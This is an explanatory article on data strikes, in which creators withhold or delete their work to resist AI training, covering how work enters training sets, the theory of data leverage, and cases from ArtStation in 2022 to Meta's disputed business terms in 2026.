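# Data strikes: creators withdrawing their work from online platforms to resist its use in AI training

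## How creative work ends up in AI training data

A data strike is a collective decision by writers, artists or other creators to withhold their work, or delete what they have already posted, so that companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) cannot train on it. Whether a strike puts any pressure on those companies depends partly on how they get the work, which often reaches them through organisations its creator has never dealt with.

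### What training is

The AI systems at issue generate text, images, sound or code on request. Each is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers using examples, which are called training data. To train a language model, software feeds it a stretch of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. The software then adjusts the numbers so that the token the author actually wrote becomes slightly more probable. Most image generators learn from pictures with captions. The software adds random noise to a picture and adjusts the model until it can estimate which noise to remove. The finished model can then turn pure noise into a new picture, guided by a user's caption.

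Language models are usually trained on between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). A 100,000-word novel is roughly 130,000 tokens, so the upper figure equals about 150 million novels. Developers want this much data because it limits what a model "knows", as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says that public and licensed data give its models breadth and quality, and that public posts from its own products help them behave as people expect. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Data Summary* gives general coverage of objects, scenes and people as a main reason for collecting pictures.

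Developers also have a reason to prefer work by humans. A model trained heavily on the output of earlier models can deteriorate, an effect researchers call model collapse, and part of the web is now machine-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) cites this risk as a reason the make-up of web archives matters, though the harm depends on how much weight a developer gives machine-written pages.

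The first stage of AI training, called pretraining, uses text on the scale of the web. Much of that text comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has scanned the public web regularly since 2008 and publishes the scans in an open archive. The archive holds more than 300 billion pages and grows by three to five billion a month. Few companies say exactly what they took from it, but *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on the language model of the same name, reports that most of the model's pretraining data came from Common Crawl, starting from a pool of 252.6 billion documents.

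Later training, called fine-tuning or post-training, uses smaller collections chosen for a purpose, such as worked answers to questions or text in a particular style. Developers may commission this material, buy it, or take it from people's conversations with a chatbot. They can also use purchased data in pretraining, so a company that paid for a book may have used it at either stage.

Developers also use some data only to test a finished or half-finished model, and testing does not change the model. *What Carries Forward? (2026)*, which examines how much developers disclose about pretraining, counts only data that went directly into building a model. It leaves out test data and data that a developer acquired but never used. A company can therefore hold a copy of a story that has had no effect on its model.

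### Three routes into a training set

A drawing or a piece of fan fiction posted online can end up in a training set even if its creator has never spoken to an AI company. A crawler can copy it, the platform that hosts it can train its own models on it, or the platform can license it to an AI developer.

A crawler is a program that automatically visits web pages and copies their content. The Organization for Transformative Works, the nonprofit that runs the free fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own (AO3), told users in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive* that Common Crawl's dataset had included AO3 pages. In December 2022 it added code asking Common Crawl not to scrape the site again, but it could not take back the existing copies. Olmo 3's developers drew on 104 Common Crawl releases from mid-2013 to late 2024, so a story that was public on AO3 before the request may have been in their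 initial pool. It would still have had to pass filters that removed pages with blocklisted words in their addresses, about 1 per cent of the pool, and then pages that a language detector did not recognise as English.

Older and less direct evidence that a commercial model was trained on fan fiction comes from vocabulary. Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI* reports that a writing tool running on OpenAI's GPT-3 had detailed knowledge of the "Omegaverse", a convention of erotic fan fiction whose terms rarely occur outside fan communities. This suggests that the training data included fan fiction, but it doesn't identify the archive, since fans post such stories in many places.

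Websites usually turn crawlers away with robots.txt, a file that states which crawlers may visit and which pages they may copy. A crawler reads the file only if its operator has programmed it to, and compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A contract can also weaken the file's protection. Legal experts thought that the business terms Meta proposed in 2026 might override the file, as Heer (2026) noted in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, but Meta then delayed the terms indefinitely, as Tameez (2026) reported in *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*. Only whoever runs a site controls its robots.txt, so the illustrator and her friend cannot write rules for their own pages on someone else's platform. A login wall gives more protection. Common Crawl omits pages that require a login, and AO3 lets writers restrict stories to registered users,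 which its operators recommend as partial protection against large-scale scraping.

Individuals also run crawlers. In April 2025 someone using the name nyuuzyou scraped seven art and fiction sites and published the datasets on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* describes about 12.6 million stories in full text, with their authors' usernames. An illustrator's drawing could have been included as an image file or as a link, depending on where it was posted. The collection took 49,382 artworks from the art site PaperDemon, according to *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an article on the fan-run wiki Fanlore, and the *Dataset Card for PaperDemon* describes archives of the image files themselves. It took titles, user identifiers and links from Artfol, another art site. Artfol corrected its members on this point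 in notices posted with its *How to Request a Takedown of Your Artwork from HuggingFace* (2025), which said the dataset held no pictures, only links that a developer could use to fetch them.

Hugging Face disabled access to the AO3 dataset after a copyright complaint. The dataset's page listed 2,244 downloads for the previous month, but the count does not show how many of the downloaders used it to train a model.

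If the illustrator instead posts her heron publicly on Instagram, Meta, which develops AI models, doesn't need a crawler to collect the picture because it already stores it. In April 2025, Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) announced that the company would begin training AI on public posts and comments by adults in the European Union, as it already did in other regions. Meta exempted private messages, unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, and gave people in the EU a form for objecting. In July 2026, Meta (2026) listed publicly shared Instagram and Facebook posts among the training data for its model Muse Spark. The friend's story would reach Meta the same way if she pasted it into a public Facebook post.

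Pinterest, where people collect and share pictures, changed its privacy policy in 2025 to cover the use of those pictures in AI training. Harrison Dupré, writing for the news site Futurism, noted that a clause allows training "regardless of when Pins were posted", which includes pictures going back to the site's start in 2010. The clause also covers training for software other than image generators, such as tools that classify body types in pictures, according to the text recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies. Users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom can file an objection.

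In the third route, the platform licenses the work to another company. Automattic, which owns the blogging services Tumblr and WordPress.com, announced in February 2024 that it was sharing public posts with selected AI companies. According to everysquarepixel, a guide for artists who want their images out of training sets, the announcement followed a report by the news site 404 Media that Automattic was preparing deals with OpenAI and with Midjourney, which makes an image generator. Automattic said it would respect opt-outs, the settings users can choose to ask that nobody train on their work. If the friend had also posted her story on Tumblr and hadn't opted out, Automattic could have shared it too.

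More recent deals have involved publishers. Digiday, a trade publication, reports that the magazine publisher People Inc. and the newspaper company USA Today Co. license content to Meta. Such a licence may cover quoting articles in a chatbot's answers, training, or both. Licensed work does go into training, since Meta's 2026 summary for Muse Spark lists licensed data alongside public data and its users' posts. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.5 Data Card* lists acquired image collections alongside open-source and publicly available ones, with some data from as late as May 2026. Whether an illustration commissioned by a magazine could end up in such a collection would depend on the rights the illustrator's contract gave the publisher. On a platform, the equivalent contract is the terms of service, which include a licence over whatever users post. That licence may outlast the post.

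### When the platform and the developer are different companies

A creator who leaves a platform deprives its operator of their work, but that operator may not train any models. If the friend deletes her stories from AO3, the losers are her readers and a nonprofit whose legal committee has told the US Copyright Office that writers should be able to opt out of training. The developers who trained on Common Crawl's copies keep their models and lose only the work she would have posted later. PaperDemon and Artfol were in a similar position in 2025. The scraper had copied their members' work, and both platforms were helping members get the copies taken down.

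The art platform DeviantArt offers an image generator called DreamUp. According to everysquarepixel's guide, DeviantArt does not train DreamUp on its members' work, and it automatically labels their uploads "NoAI" to tell outside developers that they don't have permission to train on them. An illustrator who quit in protest at the generator would therefore not be depriving DeviantArt of training data, although crawlers may already have copied her work from the site for other companies' models.

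When a writer leaves Tumblr, its owner, Automattic, has less work to license, but the AI company receiving that work notices only if enough writers leave to make the next delivery clearly worse. Meta both hosts work and trains on it, so when an artist removes a picture from Instagram, Meta loses both a post that might have held a viewer's attention and a possible training example. CNN's *Artists are quitting Instagram and Facebook* (2026) found independent artists pausing their posts on those platforms or thinking of leaving. Some had turned to Patreon or Substack, where readers can pay creators directly.

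### Four complaints

Creators object to different aspects of AI training, so a change that satisfies one may do nothing for another.

Some creators object that nobody asked their permission. Artfol drafted template letters for its members in 2025, based mainly on the point that the artist did not consent and wants the work removed. The remedy is a right to refuse, but creators disagree about its form. The Organization for Transformative Works has argued for opt-outs. A commenter under its notice replied that developers should have to ask first, because opting out puts the whole burden on writers, many of whom do not know that anyone has taken their work and some of whom are dead. Courts have so far disagreed on whether developers need permission, as the rulings listed in Hollich (2026), in *Keeping the Internet Human*, show.

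An illustrator may be willing to let a model train on her work and still want people to know that it did. Current disclosures are too general to show this. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a template in which developers report kinds of source, such as public datasets, scraped data and user data, in varying detail to protect trade secrets. The illustrator can learn from such a summary that a company trained on Instagram posts, but not whether hers were among them. Crediting her on each generated picture is harder still, because training blends the influence of millions of images into the same set of numbers. DreamUp gives credit in one narrow case, when a user asks for a picture in a DeviantArt artist's style.

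For people who make a living from their work, the grievance is often money. Tim O'Brien, a board member of the Society of Illustrators, told CNN that artists deserve "fair compensation" as well as meaningful consent, and a paid licence would partly meet that demand. It would do little for the friend. *Fanfiction in the Age of AI* (2025) describes her fanfiction community as a network of non-profit writers and readers, and The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time* lists among its unwritten rules never to charge for a story and never to steal anyone else's. If an AI company paid her, the rule against stealing would still have been broken, and she might be tempted to break the rule against charging.

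Competition from a model's output is a separate harm, since an artist who had given permission and received credit and a fee could still lose commissions to the model. Matty Burnham, a British watercolour artist, told CNN that he had found a Pinterest account impersonating him in 2024, with AI versions of his paintings on sale through fake profiles on Shopify, Facebook and Instagram. Remedies for this harm have to address how people use models, for instance by removing impersonators or labelling generated pictures. Keeping Burnham's paintings out of training sets might not have protected him, because many image generators accept a picture in a request, so anyone who can see a painting online can upload it and ask for another like it.

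## What a data strike is, and what it is for

The idea of a data strike is older than the dispute over AI-generated pictures and stories. The people who first proposed one were thinking of clicks, film ratings and Facebook posts, and some of their reasoning doesn't apply well to illustrators.

### From "data as labour" to the data strike

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and writer, suggested in his 2013 book *Who Owns the Future?* that society should treat people's data as a kind of labour. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), which he wrote with four co-authors, put the case to economists. They objected that companies treat data about users as capital, which a company creates by observing willing people. That view leaves users with nothing to negotiate over. If the data is at least partly their labour, they can ask for pay and organise to get it.

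Creators who organise would be up against very large platforms. Lanier and Weyl, in *Should we treat data as labor?*, call these platforms monopsonists, meaning buyers with so few rivals that they can hold down the price of what they buy. One remedy they list is a "data labor union" that could certify the quality of its members' data and call a strike.

Glen Weyl, an economist then at Microsoft, and Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described a union of platform users in their 2018 book *Radical Markets*. They argue that a single user cannot credibly threaten to withdraw her data from Facebook or Google, but a union with enough members could ask them all to stay away for a day. It could also route their posts through its own software and stop sending them when a company refused to pay, enforcing the picket line electronically. Facebook would lose data and advertising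 revenue at the same time, as if car workers could stop the assembly line and also stop buying cars. In his blog post *Should Facebook users organize a “union”?*, Posner asked whether the scheme was "a new dawn or dystopia".

Dutch organisers were already trying to build a union of this kind and hoped for millions of members, according to Netkwesties' *Collective representation with first data labor union*. One of the organisers invited Weyl to the European Parliament, where he recommended data strikes. The demands for such strikes were still under debate.

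*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) defined the idea precisely enough to simulate it. Earlier writers had used "boycott" and "strike" almost interchangeably, but the paper separates them by their ordinary meanings. A boycotter is a consumer who withholds something a firm wants, usually money, while a striker is a worker who stops working for it. A user of an online platform can be either or both. Someone who gives up YouTube does both, because the company loses her advertising views and the record of what she watches and likes. Someone who keeps buying from an online shop, but browses in private windows and stops rating products, is striking without boycotting.

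A data strike makes a company's software worse, so it sells less, and other users may leave too if it gets bad enough. In a boycott, the company loses purchases and advertising views directly, and if enough people leave, it also loses the savings that come with size. A boycott that includes a strike has both effects. The boycott was much more effective in the 2019 simulations, although a strike by 30 per cent of users removed about half the benefit of personalised recommendations on a small film site.

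Smart (2021), in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*, calls a data strike "a kind of digital boycott", but the difference matters in practice for creators. An artist who cancels her ChatGPT subscription but keeps posting publicly to Instagram is boycotting OpenAI while still supplying Meta with training data. If she stops posting but keeps the subscription, she withholds new training data from Meta while still paying OpenAI.

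### The 2021 definitions

In *Data Leverage*, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021) define data leverage as "the power derived from computing technologies' dependence on human-generated data". A group exerts it by taking, or threatening to take, actions with data that harm an organisation's technology or help a competitor's. They describe three types of action, which they call data levers. Data poisoning means contributing harmful data so that a model works worse. Conscious data contribution means giving data to a competitor. A data strike involves "withholding or deleting data to reduce the amount of data" that an organisation can use to train and operate its technology.

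Withholding stops the supply of new data, and people can do it without anyone's permission. Deletion removes data an organisation already holds, and it usually depends on a legal right, such as the right to erasure in the European Union's data protection law. Its effect also depends on what happens to models already trained on the data. Vincent and colleagues warn that if the organisation may keep those models, it has in effect laundered the data.

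A strike can be general or targeted. In a general strike, anyone can take part and withdraw whatever they like. The organisers of a targeted strike choose the data or the people, for example by asking participants to delete ratings of one film genre, or by recruiting the heaviest users, whose data has a disproportionate influence. The 2019 simulations included similar strikes by half the members of a group, such as horror fans or women. The service often got worse mainly for members of the same group who had not joined. That could send them to a competitor, but Vincent and colleagues recognised that it could also put people off joining the strike, because few want to make a useful service worse for others like themselves. A targeted strike by creators might concentrate on one illustration style or one small language.

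The 2021 definition includes the word "operate", so a data strike can affect more than training. A film site needs a viewer's history to recommend films to her, so her strike worsens the service at once, no matter what the site has learned from other viewers. An image generator that has already been trained doesn't need an illustrator's next drawing to run. Chatbots that look up current pages to answer questions are more like the film site, because they need new pages every day and a news publisher can withhold its own. Strikers can withhold test data as well as training data, and *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution*, from Nicholas Vincent's newsletter Data Leverage, suggests that this might be especially powerful in the short term.

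A data strike is only loosely comparable to a labour strike. In a paper summarised on The Living Library, Tae Wan Kim and Vincent ask whether people who use digital platforms are more like workers or like horses that leave manure behind, and conclude that they do a "thin form of labor". A novelist's work is clearly labour, but she did it for her readers, and the AI company never hired her. When factory workers strike, they stop making things and the factory soon runs short, whereas a novelist on a data strike may write as much as before and only stop publishing where AI developers can copy her work. Developers can also copy anything she published earlier again at almost no cost.

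### Which withdrawals count

On 22 October 2026, Megan Wimberley, founder of Cowgirl Artists of America in Oklahoma, called for artists to stop posting on Meta's platforms from 30 October to 6 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI仿作播放5000万次，Meta条款风波下艺术家用删除账号投票* (2026). Other artists joined the pause, which began on the day Meta's disputed new terms had originally been due to take effect. The protest she led fits the definition of a data strike closely because the artists acted together and withheld work over what Meta might train on. Other cases lack one of these features.

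A writer who deletes her account on her own would be on strike under the 2021 definition, which speaks of "a person". In the sense that matters for bargaining, however, a data strike is a collective decision. Vincent and colleagues think a strike can work without central leadership, as hashtag campaigns do, so her deletion would be part of a strike if she were answering a public call. Samantha Waldron, who co-founded a photography studio in Wisconsin, is somewhere in between. She deleted the studio's Facebook pages and most of its Instagram posts in November 2026, while many other artists were leaving, and said she was relieved. Not everyone who leaves a platform tries to remove their data. In an earlier study of people who deleted the dating app Grindr, only a minority tried to close their accounts or remove their data.

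**An illustrator who stops posting out of fear, alone and without making any demand, is not on a data strike.** *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (Taylor, Mire and colleagues, 2026) includes an interview with someone close to this, a maker of textiles, ceramics and prints who no longer puts any art online and shares it only "person to person". A data strike doesn't need a demand, but it does need a group of people withholding work to reduce what a company can train on, and this artist is acting alone. Smart also distinguishes withholding data merely to escape a system from withholding it to start a campaign. By that test, too, she is protecting herself, although the developer loses the same pictures as it would if she were on strike.

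Taylor and colleagues call it a data strike when fan-fiction writers remove public-facing work. Fans also use a milder version, making their stories visible only to logged-in readers. If many writers restrict access together to keep crawlers out, they are on strike against the companies that run the crawlers. They aren't boycotting anyone, and the archive keeps its writers and most of its readers.

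In August 2023 the New York Times blocked OpenAI's crawler through its robots.txt file while the two companies were negotiating and the Times was considering legal action. CNN and others also blocked it. In Data Leverage's *A Harbinger of the Future of Content?* (2023), Vincent described this as the start of a data strike, but the comparison is strained. The decision came from one company, the journalists' employer, so it was more like a supplier refusing to deliver during a contract dispute. It would be closer to a strike if many publishers acted together, and Vincent wrote in the same post that withholding works only through collective action. The Times had a great advantage over most groups of artists because it could negotiate for itself.

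Some novelists state on the copyright page that their book may not be used to train AI. *Don't train your model on my novel*, by Brown, Lamb and Byl, examined Amazon Canada's bestsellers and new releases in 15 genres around the start of 2025. After excluding books published before 2024, duplicates and other unsuitable titles, it found such statements in 29 of 187 bestsellers and 13 of 77 new releases, with almost the same frequency in self-published and traditionally published books. The statements probably have no more legal force than an ordinary copyright notice, and they do nothing against a developer that uses a pirated copy. They are an opt-out rather than a strike, because the books stay on sale. Brown and colleagues think the statements are valuable because they show a collective will and set a standard for other writers, and strikes also begin this way.

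People who stop posting answers online because they now ask a chatbot are not on strike, since they don't intend it as pressure. The fall in posts on the programming site Stack Overflow suggests that this shift may keep more text off the public web than any strike has. It may even help AI developers, who lose public answers but can collect the conversations that replace them, if their terms allow training on users' chats.

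### Three aims

People who withdraw their work may want bargaining power, protection, or simply no part in AI training, and they may achieve one of these aims without achieving the others.

A strike for **bargaining power** succeeds when the company meets one of the strikers' demands. They could demand payment, credit, a right to refuse or something unrelated to training. Brent Hecht, one of the three researchers who simulated data strikes in 2019, told Quartz that users could apply their power to privacy, greener operations or "some sort of economic outcome". The strikers must be willing to supply their work again on the right terms, because a company has little reason to concede to people who will never come back.

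**Protection** succeeds when a creator's work stays out of the model, or when the model does less damage to her market. She may be able to keep her work out by herself, at least if she has never published it online, but limiting the damage to her market depends on other people. Data Leverage points out that a system probably gets better at imitating a writer's style as it trains on more text by her or people like her. A watercolourist who hides every painting can still lose commissions to a generator that learned from other watercolourists. Staying out can also have a drawback, because a model with no data on a subject will be of little use to people who care about it, and may serve whole groups badly. Even so, many of the artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed did not want their art included.

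Refusal succeeds as soon as the person stops taking part, but it can mean giving up more than AI. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes a contributor to an online community who could not take part without also supplying AI training data, so the only way she could refuse was to stop contributing.

A creator's refusal can be justified whatever its results. Someone who believes a statement is false has sufficient reason not to sign it, however many others do. An artist who thinks a company wrongs people by training on their work without asking can have the same kind of reason to withhold hers, even if the company can manage without it. Creators who bargain accept that their work is for sale and dispute only the terms. *Interdependent Navigation and Pragmatic Disengagement* (2025) draws on the anthropologist Carole McGranahan, who holds that refusal "establishes a relationship of equals",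 whereas resistance is directed against a power that dominates. Refusal suits fan writers particularly well, since they don't sell their stories and have no price to negotiate.

Defenders of refusal add that it can be constructive. The Feminist Data Manifest-No, a set of 32 declarations by feminist scholars quoted in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (2022), pairs each refusal of harmful data practices with a commitment to better ones. Taylor and colleagues similarly see the artists they interviewed as maintaining communities where people make art for one another without AI.

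The objection is that a data strike with no effect harms only the creator who takes part. Data Leverage quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying that the "individual work of most creators isn't valuable enough for it to matter". If he is right, an artist who shares her work only person to person has given up nearly all of her potential audience without any developer noticing. The people who would have enjoyed her work also lose something, so the objection if anything understates the harm.

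The objection mostly fails against someone who refuses on principle, because she never claimed to be hurting the company and may accept what she loses by leaving. It is much stronger against those who describe refusal as a form of pressure, or who tell other artists that they have a duty to leave. A hobbyist may give up little by leaving, but a professional can lose most of her customers. Only one of the 15 artists Taylor and colleagues interviewed made a living mainly from art. Nicole McKay of a US association of artists and craftspeople told reporters that artists who depend on Meta's platforms to show and sell their work have to choose between protecting it and keeping a livelihood, 凤凰网 reported.

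### The bargaining argument

Strikers who claim bargaining power do need results. The usual reasoning is that if people withhold their data, a company's services will suffer and it will have to make concessions. Spelled out for creators, the argument has four premises:

1. Withdrawing a work keeps it from the developer.
2. The work's absence costs the developer something.
3. Enough creators can afford to stay out.
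4. Someone can turn the pressure into an agreement.

If any of these premises is false, the strike gives creators no bargaining power, although it may still serve another aim. An illustrator who only wants to keep her own drawings out of a model needs only the premise about access. In their 2019 simulations, Vincent, Hecht and Sen addressed the premise about cost. They assumed that participants could delete their data, used surveys to set a realistic number of participants, and left aside the problem of organising them.

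A strike withholds nothing if the developer already has a copy of the work or can get one elsewhere, such as by licensing it from a platform or finding it on a pirate site. A strike is most likely to deny access to work that does not yet exist, because the creator can keep it off public pages from the start. It is least likely to do so for a popular picture that other people have reposted for years. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) treats closing off this "backdoor access" as a step creators must take before they negotiate, and advises them to distribute and license their work accordingly.

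The more data a developer already has, the less it usually loses when some goes missing, and according to the 2021 framework, a company with billions of users may not notice a small strike. In the 2019 simulations of strikes by film viewers, much of the damage came from the strikers' own recommendations getting worse. An artist who withdraws her paintings does not make an image generator worse at answering her own requests, so her strike has to damage what the model does for other people. It might do so if the strikers produce most of the work on a rare subject, or if the developer needs a steady supply of new work.

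The 2019 simulations gave special weight to strikes by about 30 per cent of users, because surveys in Europe and the United States had found that between 28 and 35 per cent of consumers had at some time boycotted a product or bought one for political reasons. Those surveys are a poor guide to how many artists will stop posting. Switching brands of coffee is easy for a shopper, and a viewer on a data strike can go on watching films. Vincent and his co-authors counted this ease among the data strike's main attractions. A professional illustrator, however, has to withhold the work that brings in her customers, and a rival who keeps posting may pick them up. Publishers have the same problem, since a newspaper that embraces AI might out-compete one that stays out.

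**Agreement.** Even a developer harmed by the loss of the work needs someone to negotiate with, who can say what the strikers want and promise that the work will return. Vincent, Prewitt and Li propose trusted organisations that would represent large groups of creators and bargain over payment, limits on what developers do with the work, and reporting. They also ask governments to clarify that such joint bargaining does not break competition law, which in many countries restricts independent sellers from fixing terms together. Without such an organisation, a company may still give way, but no agreement would prevent it from changing course later. Meta postponed its disputed terms indefinitely on 5 November 2026, the day before Wimberley's pause was due to end. Whatever the reason for the delay, the company had signed no agreement with the artists and remained free to bring the terms back.

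## What happened when creators withdrew their work, 2022 to 2026

Creators have been pulling work from platforms over AI since late 2022. The best-documented case, the dispute over Meta's business terms in the autumn of 2026, is also one of the hardest to interpret because publishers, courts and regulators were pressing the company in the same weeks.

### Meta, October and November 2026

On 15 October 2026 Nieman Lab, a journalism publication at Harvard, reported on new commercial terms that Meta planned to apply to business accounts from 30 October. The terms covered anyone who managed a page, ran advertisements or sent marketing messages, which may well include working artists. Ortutay and Ciobanu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*, that account holders would have authorised Meta to "index, cache, analyze,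 collect, retrieve, or crawl" web pages associated with the account. The full clause, which Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026) reproduced, would also have let Meta "create test credentials", so it may have reached pages that require a login. *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause* (Cole, 2026) reported that Meta could then have used the content to develop, improve and "train" its products.

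Meta already trained on public posts. Its new business terms added the artist's own website, including a portfolio or shop that she might have kept off Instagram or tried to protect with robots.txt. In *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, Heer (2026) found no way to refuse except by deleting the account. He suspected that Meta wanted permission by contract because American courts have disagreed about fair use, the copyright exception that AI developers rely on when they train without asking.

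Meta rejected this reading. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the crawling was meant to collect accurate product information for advertisements and recommendations and was "not about scraping news sites". The company also said the terms did not override robots.txt, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Publishers face Oct. 30 deadline over Meta’s updated crawling terms*.

Megan Wimberley, who called the terms a major breach of trust, launched her week-long pause in posting on 22 October under the name "Meta blackout". Press reports describe her objection to the terms but no list of demands. Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group, urged publishers to go further and delete their Facebook pages, Instagram business accounts and Meta advertising tools before 30 October. Its director, James Rosewell, said the timing mattered because it is hard to remove content from a model that has already been trained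 on it.

An artist who stopped posting for a week withheld only new pictures, which Meta could already train on. Her business account stayed open, so Meta would still have had permission to crawl her website once the terms took effect. Deleting the account seemed to be the only way to avoid giving that permission. Samantha Waldron, the Wisconsin photographer, deleted pages and posts, turned her studio's Instagram business account into a personal one and removed its outside links, 凤凰网 reported. That might have avoided giving the permission, because the terms applied only to business accounts, but Rosewell believed they would cover any business using Meta, whatever type of account it had.

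Nobody has published a count of the people who paused or left. CNN spoke to more than a dozen artists, and Nicole McKay of the Guild of Artists and Artisans told CNN that many artists in the United States had begun removing their accounts (quoted in Slashdot's *Artists Are Quitting Facebook and Instagram*, 2026). Some of their farewell messages cited Meta's politics, so AI training was not everyone's only reason.

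Meta made concessions in stages. On 16 October it removed the word "train" and limited its use of scraped content to "advertising and business products", according to Tameez. The American media lawyer Matt Topic said the remaining word "develop" was broad enough to include training. On 23 October Meta postponed the start date from 30 October to 20 November. Five days later Stone promised a full consultation with "industry groups and leaders" before any change. On 5 November the company took down the preview of the terms and set no new date. The pause did not affect Meta's existing practice of training on public posts.

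By then the opposition went well beyond artists. On 16 October the News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents American news publishers, called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal". British politicians and German publishers asked regulators to intervene on 21 October. Maria Pallante, head of the Association of American Publishers, argued that by writing such terms Meta was implicitly admitting that it needed permission to use creative works. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which lobbies for copyright owners, added its own statement on 27 October. A Democratic and a Republican senator also asked Mark Zuckerberg to withdraw the terms.

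The Oslo District Court ruled in favour of Norwegian media companies in the same week that they took legal action against Meta, as the Norwegian Media Businesses' Association (MBL) announced on 28 October in *Norwegian Media Companies Prevail in Court Against Meta* (2026). The court suspended Meta's commercial terms until a full assessment of their legality. Ortutay and Ciobanu write that 180 companies requested the injunction, while EconoTimes' *Meta Leaves Commercial Terms Rollout Date Open as Norwegian Court Pauses Changes* (2026) cites MBL as saying that ten brought the case. A Brazilian court also issued a preliminary injunction. On 30 October the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an inquiry into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position by imposing unfair terms on publishers and advertisers.

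The Norwegian companies demanded that Meta respect publishers' objections to scraping, use journalism in AI products only under a separate, voluntary and paid agreement, and not marginalise publishers who refused to sign.

The order of events limits how much credit the artists can claim. Meta dropped the word "train" six days before Wimberley announced the blackout. It moved the starting date the day after her announcement, which was a week before anyone was due to stop posting and just after publishers and politicians had made their own appeals. When Stone promised consultation, he wrote that Meta had "heard publishers' feedback". Only the indefinite pause came during the blackout, on its seventh day, when Meta also faced two injunctions and a competition inquiry. Some of the deletions came later, and Wimberley was still removing her accounts in late November.

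InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram через використання їхніх робіт* (2026), a Ukrainian retelling of CNN's report, nevertheless credits pressure from the creative community for both delays. Artists did add to the bad publicity, and Meta has not said which complaints influenced it, so their part may have been larger than the dates suggest. But newspapers with an injunction could put much more direct pressure on the company than an uncounted group of artists who stopped posting for a week, and the evidence does not show that the artists' withdrawal caused the pause.

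### ArtStation, 2022

ArtStation, owned by Epic Games, is a portfolio site where many film and game artists look for work. In December 2022, members noticed that the site was featuring AI-generated pictures. They objected to competing with these pictures for attention, and to developers training image generators on human artists' portfolios. Many wanted ArtStation to ban AI images and to treat members' work as off limits for AI training unless the artist agreed.

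Artists protested on ArtStation by uploading the same anti-AI image over and over until it filled much of the page that shows popular work. This was closer to a sit-in than a data strike, because most of them left their existing work in place and only some emptied their portfolios. Nobody published a figure for either group.

ArtStation took down some of the protest images, saying they broke its rules, and declined to ban AI art. It then introduced a "NoAI" tag that artists could add to their projects. The tag put a notice on the page prohibiting AI developers from using the work, and ArtStation changed its terms to forbid training on tagged projects. This was a concession, but artists had asked for protection by default and instead had to opt out. Like robots.txt, the notice works only if crawler operators choose to respect it.

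Complaints about AI pictures on ArtStation lasted much longer than the protest. In September 2026, nearly four years later, Foley (2026) commented in *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, published by the design magazine Creative Bloq, that some artists thought there was an easier solution.

### LOFTER and Xiaohongshu, 2023

LOFTER, a blogging site owned by the Chinese company NetEase, is popular with fan artists. In March 2023 it tested an image generator, and artists suspected that LOFTER had trained it on their posts. Some deleted their work or announced they were leaving, and they wanted the tool removed. LOFTER denied using its members' work and withdrew the tool.

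The artists quickly got what they asked for, without a court or regulator. If LOFTER's denial that it had trained on their pictures was true, it gave up a product that competed with its artists, but their pictures had never been in the training data. If the denial was false, withdrawing the tool did not establish what had happened to the copies.

Later in 2023 illustrators made a similar accusation against Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for sharing pictures and shopping tips. They said that its image generator, Trik AI, which specialised in traditional Chinese styles, produced pictures that resembled their own. Some posted anti-AI images and stopped uploading their work, though again nobody recorded how many. Four illustrators sued, and the Beijing Internet Court heard their case in June 2024. A lawsuit suited their complaint better than a halt in posting, because withholding new pictures could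 not undo what they said the company had already done with old ones.

### Fan fiction, 2023

The fan-fiction protest of 2023 began after fans found that a GPT-3 writing tool could generate text with details from the Omegaverse, a fan-fiction genre. Writers on Archive of Our Own concluded that someone had trained a model on their stories. They had no agreed list of demands, but most wanted the copying to stop.

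Many fan fiction writers restricted their stories to readers with an account. Kit Loffstadt, who had written fan fiction for more than 20 years, told The New York Times in July 2023 that she had stopped posting in May and locked her writing. In June, she and dozens of others also published a flood of absurd stories to confuse any company collecting them. There is no reliable count of the writers who locked their work because of AI.

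The archive supported the writers, so they had no concessions to win from it. The companies that had trained models on fan fiction gave none and could keep using those models.

The protest failed as a way of bargaining, but locking gave some of the writers partial protection. In 2025 nyuuzyou scraped stories that were open to the public, so a writer who had restricted hers in 2023 was better placed than one who had relied on the archive to keep crawlers away. Locking also shut out readers without accounts.

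### Stack Overflow, 2024

On 6 May 2024, Stack Overflow announced a partnership that would let OpenAI use the site's answers in ChatGPT and to improve its models. Some of the volunteers who had written those answers responded by trying to remove them. They had no organised campaign or common demand. Some users complained that nobody had asked them, and others doubted that a chatbot would give them the credit that the site's public licence requires.

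The site does not let users delete an answer once the person who asked the question has accepted it, because later readers may depend on it, so some users replaced their answers with protest messages. One programmer wrote on the social network Mastodon that moderators had reversed his edits within an hour and suspended his account for seven days. Others described similar treatment, but neither they nor the company gave a total.

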